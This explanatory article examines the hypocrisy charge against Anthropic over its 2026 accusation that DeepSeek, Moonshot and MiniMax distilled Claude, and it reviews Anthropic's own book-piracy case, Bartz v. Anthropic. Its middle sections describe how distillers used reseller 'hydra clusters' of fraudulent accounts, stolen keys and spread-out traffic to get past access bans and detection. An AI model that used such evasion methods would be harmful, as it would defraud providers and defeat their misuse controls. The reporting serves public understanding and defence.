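# The hypocrisy charge against Anthropic over its distillation accusation

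## What did Anthropic accuse the three companies of?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that answer questions, write text and computer code, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers and training their own models on them. Elon Musk and many others called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained its own models on books and web pages without their owners' permission. The strength of that charge depends heavily on what Anthropic says the companies did and which part of it Anthropic objects to.

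### Pretraining and distillation

A model gets most of its knowledge of language and the world in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. A training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Developers assemble much of the collection by scraping, which means copying web pages in bulk with an automated program. The collection also includes books.

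Later stages of training prepare the model for particular kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring system rates the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that rated better. The scoring system is often itself a language model, called a reward model.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). In the simplest form, a developer collects a large set of questions, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to produce the same answers. The student gains some of the teacher's skill, and its developer avoids much of the work and expense of building the teacher.

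Other companies' software connects to Claude through an API, a paid interface that receives requests and returns the model's answers. Anthropic measured the Chinese campaigns by the number of exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer. An exchange can be a single line or many pages of code, so the count only roughly indicates how much material was exchanged. Every customer accepts Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models.

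### What each company wanted from Claude

Anthropic made the accusation on its website in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total, to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and a little over 150,000, or about one per cent, to DeepSeek. DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three, and Bloomberg named it first in the headline of *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

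MiniMax is a Shanghai company that had gone public in Hong Kong that January. Anthropic said it was after Claude's skill at "agentic" coding, in which a model works through a programming job over many steps, and its ability to use and coordinate other software while doing so. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch is weak evidence on its own, because many ordinary customers also move quickly to a better model, but it fits well with an aim of copying the best system available.

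Anthropic said that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, targeted a wider range of capabilities: reasoning over long tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis, image interpretation, and the development of agents that operate a computer as a person would. It said Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the intermediate work a model produces before its final answer. These traces are good training material because a student model can learn from them how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

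DeepSeek's campaign was tiny by comparison, but Anthropic described some of its uses in more detail. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind an answer already given, which yields worked solutions in bulk. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Collecting Claude's judgements of other answers is a less obvious kind of distillation than copying its prose. DeepSeek also collected "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably using these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from topics that China censors.

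### How they got access

The three companies could not buy access to Claude from Anthropic, which does not sell it in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Anthropic's reason as "legal, regulatory, and security risks". According to Anthropic, the companies instead used commercial proxy services, which obtain access to Claude and other leading models and resell it to people who cannot get it directly.

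The resellers depend on large networks of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic called "hydra clusters". They spread requests across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, and when Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A single request may look harmless. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might send. According to Anthropic, tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt revealed the campaigns, because they came from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all targeted one narrow ability.

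Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added that the resellers open accounts with false identities, use fake or stolen payment cards, and take API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software) from legitimate users. If a Chinese developer bought access from an independent reseller, the reseller rather than the developer may have committed the fraud, though a developer that knew of the ban could hardly have thought the access was legitimate. MiniMax's case is different if Anthropic is right. In September Anthropic claimed that MiniMax had set up its own reseller behind a shell company that did not disclose the connection. That service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

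### The evidence for naming them

Identifying who is behind a distillation campaign is a separate problem from detecting it, and is harder when the traffic comes through a middleman. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on matching IP addresses, technical data attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

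Anthropic's evidence differs by company. It found DeepSeek accounts with synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods, and says it traced them to specific researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined request data with infrastructure clues, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. A link to named employees would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it.

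In February, readers had to take Anthropic's attributions largely on trust. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter, but its post only described the evidence. The post has no internet addresses, logs or account records, and it does not identify the researchers, the resellers or the companies that corroborated the findings. It gives no start or end dates for the campaigns, and its sample prompt only approximates the real ones. Anthropic shared its technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". There are ordinary reasons to withhold such details from the public, since a detailed account of how a company catches evaders would help them avoid detection.

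Anthropic also did not measure what the companies had gained. It asserted that the rapid progress of these developers depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but gave no comparison of a Chinese model with and without the Claude data. The exchange counts, if correct, show only how much the companies collected.

The case for the attributions has since become stronger. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory saying that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had run distillation campaigns against American models. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024 and said they targeted Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and Grok, which is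 made by Musk's xAI. They dated Moonshot's collection from Claude and GPT to mid-2025. The agencies may have drawn partly on Anthropic's own indicators, so their finding is not wholly independent, but it also covers attacks on other companies' systems, which Anthropic's logs would not show.

Anthropic later made separate accusations involving much larger numbers than those in its February post. It reported over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about eighty times what it had attributed to DeepSeek in February. It also alleged that both companies had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as those of their own models, and saved exchanges for training. It attributed the largest campaign, over 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba, which it had not named in February.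 Musk and the other early critics were responding to the February accusations.

### How the companies and the Chinese government responded

None of the three companies had responded to the February accusation, publicly or to journalists' requests, when TechInformed published its account. *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, Lv and Zhang's report for the Chinese business news service Yicai on 24 February, included no comment from them either. Investors did not seem alarmed. MiniMax's shares were up 5.5 per cent late that morning, after falling more than 13 per cent the day before. In September, none of the six companies in the American advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. A company facing possible sanctions has reasons to keep quiet whether or not it is guilty, so the silence doesn't show whether the accusations are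 true.

The Chinese government did answer later versions of the charge. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, American officials accused it of distilling American models to build it and threatened sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry's spokesperson called the accusations baseless, without legal backing and "a double standard", and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while maintaining that distillation is widespread in both countries. The claim that distillation is widespread makes the denial harder to believe, and the companies would not need the double standard as an excuse if they had never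 distilled American models. When the advisory came out in September, a Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed it as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

### What Anthropic objects to

Anthropic has long supported American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and in the post it used the campaigns to defend them. Some observers had taken the speed of Chinese progress as a sign that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that part of this progress came from distillation. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so restricting them would hinder both training new models and copying existing ones. It also warned that distilled models would probably lack the safeguards built into the originals.

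The timing of Anthropic's post drew attention. On 12 February, OpenAI had sent a congressional committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of similar conduct, and a day later Google had disclosed an attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning with more than 100,000 prompts. TechInformed cites Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, who suggested that Anthropic might have gone public partly to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. That may well be so, and it is a reason to read the post as advocacy, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fake.

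Anthropic said the companies had "illicitly" extracted Claude's capabilities, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It cited no statute and announced no lawsuit. Some press reports made the accusation sound more like a criminal charge. The Hacker News wrote that the companies had extracted the capabilities "illegally", and Fortune (2026) wrote that they were accused of violating "corporate law".

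Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and noted that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. It objected to competitors using the method to acquire the abilities of another developer's model, and using false accounts to hide their identity. In September, Anthropic defined distillation as illicit when a developer secretly copies the abilities of someone else's model into its own, on an industrial scale and without permission.

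Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said in an interview quoted by TechInformed that the line between legitimate use and "adversarial exploitation" is often blurry. A company that buys access openly and later trains on a few thousand saved answers may be breaking its contract, even though its conduct is neither covert nor industrial in scale. Anthropic describes the February campaigns as industrial in scale, covert and unauthorized. It was the complaint about permission that exposed Anthropic to the charge of hypocrisy, because critics said it had never asked the people whose writing went into Claude.

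## What did Musk and the other critics say?

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with Anthropic, replied on 23 February, the day Anthropic made the accusation. In a post on X, which he owns, he wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale" and had paid "multi-billion dollar settlements" for the theft, adding, "This is just a fact." In another post that day, he joked about the Chinese companies stealing what Anthropic had stolen from human programmers. The mention of programmers was pointed, because Anthropic had said that MiniMax and Moonshot were both after Claude's coding skill.

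### Musk's case against Anthropic

Musk relied on a Community Note for evidence. Volunteer users of X write these short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them, but they have no official standing. *Elon Musk criticises Anthropic over allegations about AI model training practices* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Musk shared screenshots of a note listing two lawsuits. Anthropic had settled one for $1.5 billion, over more than seven million books pirated from shadow libraries, websites that offer unauthorised copies for free download. The other was a $3 billion claim that Anthropic had torrented (downloaded through a file-sharing network) more than 20,000 songs. The note said that Anthropic and its staff had built their models on stolen creative work and "then complain when others extract their outputs". Musk wrote of several settlements worth billions, but the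 note lists only one.

Musk also reshared other people's posts, including some that urged users not to trust Anthropic. He had already attacked the company before this dispute. In September 2025 he wrote that winning was never a possible outcome for Anthropic, and in February, when it raised $30 billion, he called its models "misanthropic and evil", as the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* recounts. In *Elon Musk Calls Anthropic Guilty Of Stealing AI Training Data*, Gairola (2026) treated the distillation posts as an escalation of this feud. Some critics of Anthropic didn't welcome Musk as an ally, and pointed out that people had asked similar questions about xAI's training data.

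In March, Musk asked publicly whether there was a more hypocritical company than Anthropic. His tone changed in May, when SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to lease Anthropic the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) attributed the deal partly to money, since Musk had idle computing capacity, and partly to his rivalry with OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. By 9 July he had written "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He was replying to a user who had suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its computers, and he conceded that the company led the industry and had released the best models. He did not mention training data, so he did not withdraw the accusation of theft.

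### Training without permission

Musk was one of many critics in February. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that numerous critics saw little difference between Anthropic's scraping of the public internet and what the Chinese companies had done. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described the reaction online and among industry watchers as "notably skeptical". One Reddit commenter wrote "How the turn tables," quoting the television comedy *The Office*. Anthropic was facing a separate case at the time over scraping content from Reddit.

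*You've Stolen Data Too* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes Stephen Pimentel, who called it "deeply ironic" for AI developers to object when others distil their models through public APIs. He argued that distillation is "closely analogous" to pretraining, for which developers use data that is often under copyright. He summed up the developers' position as "I can use others' data without permission; no one can use mine without permission."

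Pimentel's argument depends on fewer facts than Musk's. Musk's claim that Anthropic had stolen and had paid for it depends on how Anthropic obtained particular works and on what the lawsuits established. Pimentel's argument requires only that Anthropic used other people's text without asking, which would be true even if every court found the copying lawful. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* notes that developers commonly presume such training is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. A developer who relies on that rule has accepted that training without permission is sometimes acceptable. Pimentel challenges such a developer to explain why it should be unacceptable when the text comes from the developer's own model.

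People who accused Anthropic of inconsistency disagreed about whether it is wrong to train a model on others' work without permission. Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "They robbed the robbers." Another compared Anthropic to a zoo that complains about the theft of animals it had itself kidnapped from the jungle. Both jokes imply that the first taking was wrong, and the one about the zoo also implies that Anthropic never properly owned what it lost. But a critic on X told Anthropic that it had "trained on the open internet" and now spoke of attacks "when others learn from you". That critic thought the Chinese companies were only learning, as Anthropic had before them. The charge of a double standard fits either view, because it requires only that the two practices be judged the same way.

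### Payment, openness and lobbying

Other critics thought that the Chinese companies had behaved better than Anthropic because they were customers. Developers pay to use Claude through the API, whereas Anthropic paid nothing for most of the web pages it scraped. Swapna Kumar Panda complained on X that Anthropic saw nothing wrong in training on others' work "for free of cost", and asked, "if others are training by paying your model, it's illegal? Unethical?" Another user sarcastically suggested that Anthropic ask the Chinese companies to contribute to the huge bill it would face for scanning books without giving authors any rights. Panda's argument assumes that the payments were legitimate. Anthropic did not allege until September that resellers had used fake and stolen payment cards.

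Critics also contrasted what the two sides do with their finished models. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private and sells access. The critics argued that the Chinese companies therefore give something back to the public whose writing all these models depend on. Guanxin, a column in the Chinese outlet Guancha, made a privacy argument for open models, translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Anthropic had claimed to trace some accounts to individual researchers using data attached to their requests. The columnist inferred that customers of closed models have no protected privacy, and said Anthropic had inadvertently become "the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI".

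ChinaTalk found that a little presumptuous. Companies that publish open models also sell access to them through APIs and can watch those customers just as closely, so the benefit goes only to people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. Some American legislators think openness makes the offence worse. In April, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, announced a joint investigation of Chinese models. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, the investigation includes the redistribution of "stolen capabilities" as open-weight models that anyone in the world can download.

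Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Kanchwala wrote that the company had clearly designed its announcement to build pressure around American export controls on AI chips, which Anthropic's post openly defended. The Chinese outlet 36Kr called the post a lobbying document and connected it with Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had summoned Anthropic the same day the post appeared. In 36Kr's view, Anthropic was invoking a Chinese threat to win a contract dispute.

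If that was the plan, it failed. A few days later President Trump barred Anthropic from federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. The suspicion of lobbying is separate from the charge of hypocrisy, though critics often treated them as one. A company could exaggerate a threat to influence policy, or describe it accurately, whether or not it had asked authors for permission to use their work.

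### Support for Anthropic, and its own reply

Anthropic found more sympathy among people who work on security. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argued that private companies' technical defences would not deter Chinese developers and that the government should act. Part of its argument was that developers who extract the abilities of leading models avoid the computing, engineering and safety costs of producing them, and so undermine the businesses that do pay. But the article put more weight on the danger that these abilities would reach China's military and intelligence services through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. That danger would be just as serious however Anthropic had obtained its own training data.

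Anthropic seems never to have replied directly to the charge of hypocrisy. The closest it came was in the February post, which it wrote before the critics spoke. In that post, as Tangermann quotes it, Anthropic complained of competitors who use distillation to acquire another developer's capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". It also distinguished acceptable from unacceptable distillation, but critics asked how distilling Claude differs from training Claude on other people's writing.

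### The same charge before and after February

OpenAI had faced the same criticism in January 2025, when it said that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. Google faced it earlier in February 2026, after complaining about attempts to copy Gemini. Tangermann called Google's hypocrisy "palpable", because the company had for years scraped the internet to train its models without compensating copyright holders, and had been sued several times as a result. Google had not said who was responsible for the copying attempts, while Anthropic named three companies and soon added a much larger one.

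In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group, and its AI laboratory Qwen of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It sent the letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the alleged activity at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. That is nearly twice as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to three companies combined in February, from a similar number of accounts.

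The operators wanted Claude's software engineering and agentic reasoning, its most commercially valuable skills according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Piyush Sharma, who runs the AI security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with so many exchanges "the goal was clearly replication". He added that if a model has learned to reason about weaknesses in software, anyone who copies its behaviour also copies that ability. Anthropic also raised security in the letter, warning that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's advanced models.

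Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the next accusation on 22 July. He wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, to develop its new Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, which let it switch quickly between "multiple methods of access to avoid detection". He also alleged that it had trained models on restricted Nvidia hardware, some of it through Thailand. Like Anthropic, he objected only to covert, industrial-scale distillation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's conduct "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

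Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3. AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". But Anthropic had first launched Fable in June, and 1 July was the day it became available again after the US government restricted access to it. The dates he gave also don't rule out that Moonshot had distilled older American models, as Kratsios's wider allegation implied.

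Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the government's claims "political" and "reckless". They argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation cannot be theft of intellectual property. That legal argument does not imply that Anthropic is a hypocrite. But CyberScoop also mentioned the older complaint, made by critics and in several ongoing lawsuits, that OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on other people's content, taken "almost entirely without consent or compensation".

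### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators called the February accusation "the thief crying thief". According to ChinaTalk, many outlets argued that Anthropic had trained on internet data scraped without authorisation, then presented distillation by Chinese companies as a foreign attack that called for government intervention. Chinese commentators already had reasons to dislike Anthropic, which had cut off Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and had lobbied harder than its rivals for limits on China's access to computing power. A few days after the accusation, Chinese social media users enjoyed seeing the US government threaten Anthropic with the same label as Huawei.

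Xinzhi Observatory, another column in Guancha, was more sympathetic. It argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers highly capable AI dangerous in anyone's hands, and that this explains both his complaint about Chinese distillation and his refusal to give the American military unrestricted use of Claude. The columnist acknowledged that Anthropic had contributed to an American story about competition with China, but thought the company was really motivated by concern about the spread of dangerous capabilities rather than by hostility to any country.

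At first, the Chinese government simply denied the accusations. On 23 April the White House science office issued a memorandum alleging "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China, to distil American systems. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the allegations groundless and urged the United States to stop trying to contain Chinese technology.

State media made the charge of hypocrisy more directly. In the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) responded to the Alibaba accusation with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Musk's February post in full, although by June Musk's company was Anthropic's landlord, and also cited Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told them that Anthropic was stigmatising competitors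 to divert attention from its own misuse of data. He also accused it of trying to "kick away the ladder", meaning that it wanted to stop others from advancing the way it had. Tian said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources and better algorithms, and did not concede that they had done anything comparable.

On 27 July, after the accusation against Moonshot, China's Commerce Ministry complained of a "double standard". Musk compared distillation with taking books and code, whereas the ministry said American companies had distilled Chinese models. In CSET's translation, its spokesperson also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases, and nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. The spokesperson did not name any American company that had distilled a Chinese model. Unless Anthropic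 had done so, the ministry had shown a double standard in Washington's treatment of the two countries' companies, but not in Anthropic's conduct.

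## Was Musk right that Anthropic stole data and paid billions?

Musk was right about the most important part and exaggerated the rest. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the authors and publishers who sued over them. But it has made only one such settlement, and $1.5 billion isn't "multi-billion". The judge also ruled that training Claude on books was lawful, though he objected to Anthropic downloading and keeping the pirated copies.

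The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, began in August 2024, when the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued in federal court in San Francisco.

### How Anthropic acquired its books

Most of the details come from *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued on 23 June, in which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted extensively from Anthropic's internal documents. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. By the end of February, Ben Mann, one of the founders, had downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. In June he downloaded at least five million copies from the shadow library Library Genesis, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup wrote that Mann and the company knew each time that the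 copies were pirated. The collections overlapped, so there were fewer titles than copies, and Anthropic ended up with five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

Anthropic could have bought the books, but Alsup concluded that it "preferred to steal them". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to a document the authors put in evidence, but it kept the files.

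In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little of the slog as possible. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had kept going, since another large technology company soon reached one with a major publisher. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic had already pirated some of these books, including works by all three plaintiffs.

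Musk's phrase "training data" is accurate for some of the pirated books. Anthropic put the pirated and scanned books into one central library, which it planned to keep forever, and its engineers chose sets of books from the library for training. Anthropic trained models on portions of all three pirated collections, but not on every book it had downloaded. It is unclear which books went into which model, partly because Anthropic resisted putting that information before the court. It gave the authors a spreadsheet showing the make-up of various training sets and then took it back. Alsup held such gaps against the company.

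He also said Anthropic wanted books so much because it had come to believe they were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, and because it particularly valued good writing. Without books, it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. This is awkward for Anthropic because it later complained that competitors were acquiring its capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

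### Why the judge allowed training but not the pirated library

Anthropic asked Alsup to rule before any trial that its copying was fair use. Courts decide this by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Anthropic said it had used the books for one purpose, training. The authors said that building a permanent library was a separate use that needed its own justification. Alsup agreed with the authors on that point, so he considered training, scanning and the pirated library separately.

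Alsup found training on the books easy to justify. He called it "exceedingly transformative", meaning it did something new with the books instead of taking their place. He accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the books almost word for word. This did not change his conclusion, because software filtered the models' output before it reached users, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy.

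The authors also argued that training would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He also held that copyright did not entitle them to a market in licences for training, even if one could develop. Only the second factor, the expressive nature of the books, counted against Anthropic.

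He allowed the scanning for a narrower reason unrelated to AI. Anthropic had paid for the print books and was entitled to keep them. Each scan replaced a paper copy that the company destroyed, so the number of copies did not rise, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had received a scan. Anthropic had only changed the books into a format that was easier to store and search.

All four factors counted against the pirated library. Anthropic had paid nothing for these books, and Alsup wrote that the downloads displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy". The company kept the files even after deciding it would never train on them, and hundreds of engineers could make further copies. Anthropic compared its conduct with Google's copying of whole books for a search tool, which other courts had allowed. But Google had used authorised copies from university libraries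 and had taken great care to keep its own copies secure. Alsup also quoted Anthropic's statement at the hearing that you can't claim a research purpose and then "take any textbook you want". He wrote that buying a copy later would not excuse the earlier download, though it might affect the damages.

Judge Alsup doubted that a developer could ever lawfully download a pirated copy of a book that was for sale, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it. He didn't have to decide that question, because Anthropic had kept its copies.

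Alsup wrote that authors cannot stop anyone from learning from their books, which a critic of Anthropic could cite to defend training on Claude's answers. He also wrote that a reader may have to pay to get a book, which Anthropic could cite against companies that obtained those answers through fake accounts. The ruling is less useful for judging Anthropic's web scraping, because the authors sued over books and neither side asked Alsup to rule on web pages.

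### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies, then allowed the case to proceed as a class action on behalf of other copyright owners. American law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the works that the settlement eventually covered, damages would have totalled between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class decision, but agreed to settle in August 2025 while that request was pending.

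Under the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.5 billion and gets none of it back if some owners don't claim. The money covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before legal costs, roughly four times the usual minimum. The list is much shorter than seven million partly because of duplicates, and partly because it includes only books that had a standard identification number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. It also leaves out books Anthropic took only from Books3.

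In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of these works, including for training, up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and over anything Anthropic has done since that date, so the settlement is not a licence for future training. According to AI Law Wiki, a reference site, the settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated datasets. Under Alsup's ruling, the authors had no basis for demanding that Anthropic destroy the models as well, because he had held the training itself to be lawful.

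Anthropic did not admit liability in its public comments on the settlement. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, presented the case as a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use" and said the company looked forward to closing the matter, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026).

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and has since retired. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. At that stage a judge decides whether the settlement is fair to the people it binds and does not rule on whether the defendant broke the law. By the time of final approval, owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works, and 350 had validly opted out, removing 1,802 works from the settlement. Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection, including those from authors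 whose books did not qualify because they were unregistered.

She also cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they had requested to about $101.5 million, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* by Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad practices in publishing. The update cites the writer Courtney Milan's calculation that this leaves about $3,127 for each claimed work. Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally share that sum equally with their publishers.

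Three appeals followed in August. Law firms filed two of them seeking fees for themselves, and neither seems likely to change what authors receive. A class member filed the third on 31 August, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. The ordinary deadline had passed twelve days earlier, but Writer Beware reported that the appeal was apparently not too late and might delay the payments. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reported that in September the court nevertheless approved a notice telling claimants to expect the first payments by 15 November.

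### How accurate was Musk's post?

"Stealing" is harsh, but Alsup, a federal judge, used the same language in his ruling. He wrote that Anthropic "stole the works for its central library" and referred to its "liability for the theft". Copyright infringement and theft are different legal wrongs, and the authors sued for infringement, but Musk can hardly be faulted for using the judge's word in a social media post. "At massive scale" is also fair for seven million copies.

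"Guilty" is too strong. *Bartz* was a civil case, in which a court can find a defendant liable but not guilty, and Anthropic settled before a jury could consider the pirated copies. CADE's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors* reports that Alsup found that the company had infringed copyright. His order came close to that, but formally he only refused to let Anthropic win on the pirated copies before trial, and he accepted the authors' version of the facts, as a judge must at that stage. When he later reviewed the settlement, he called their case on the downloading strong but said that success at trial was not assured. Still, he had rejected Anthropic's main defence, and Anthropic then agreed to pay a very large sum rather than face the trial.

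Anthropic had agreed to one settlement, for $1.5 billion, not the "multi-billion dollar settlements" Musk described. He may have added in the $3 billion lawsuit that music publishers had filed less than four weeks before his post. The Community Note he shared mentioned both cases and distinguished them correctly. It was also early to say that Anthropic had paid, because the settlement had only preliminary approval in February and Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. The note wrongly linked the $1.5 billion to more than seven million books, when the settlement compensates the owners of about 482,000.

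Correcting the figures does little to weaken the charge of hypocrisy. A company that knowingly took millions of pirated books and agreed to pay $1.5 billion is open to the criticism whether or not there was a second settlement. What Musk meant by stealing training data matters more. If he meant that Anthropic took books it could have bought, the court record supports him. Many people who repeated the accusation meant that training on other people's work without permission is itself theft, and Alsup ruled for Anthropic on that question. The settlement left his ruling in place. *Bartz* does not support Musk's joke about human programmers, because the case did not concern computer code.

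### The music publishers' suits

The $3 billion claim came out of an older dispute. Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023, alleging that it infringed their copyrights in the lyrics of at least 500 songs. Music publishers own rights in compositions, including lyrics, rather than in recordings. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee declined to bar Anthropic from using the lyrics while the case continued. Claims Journal (2025) reported that she thought the request was too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm.

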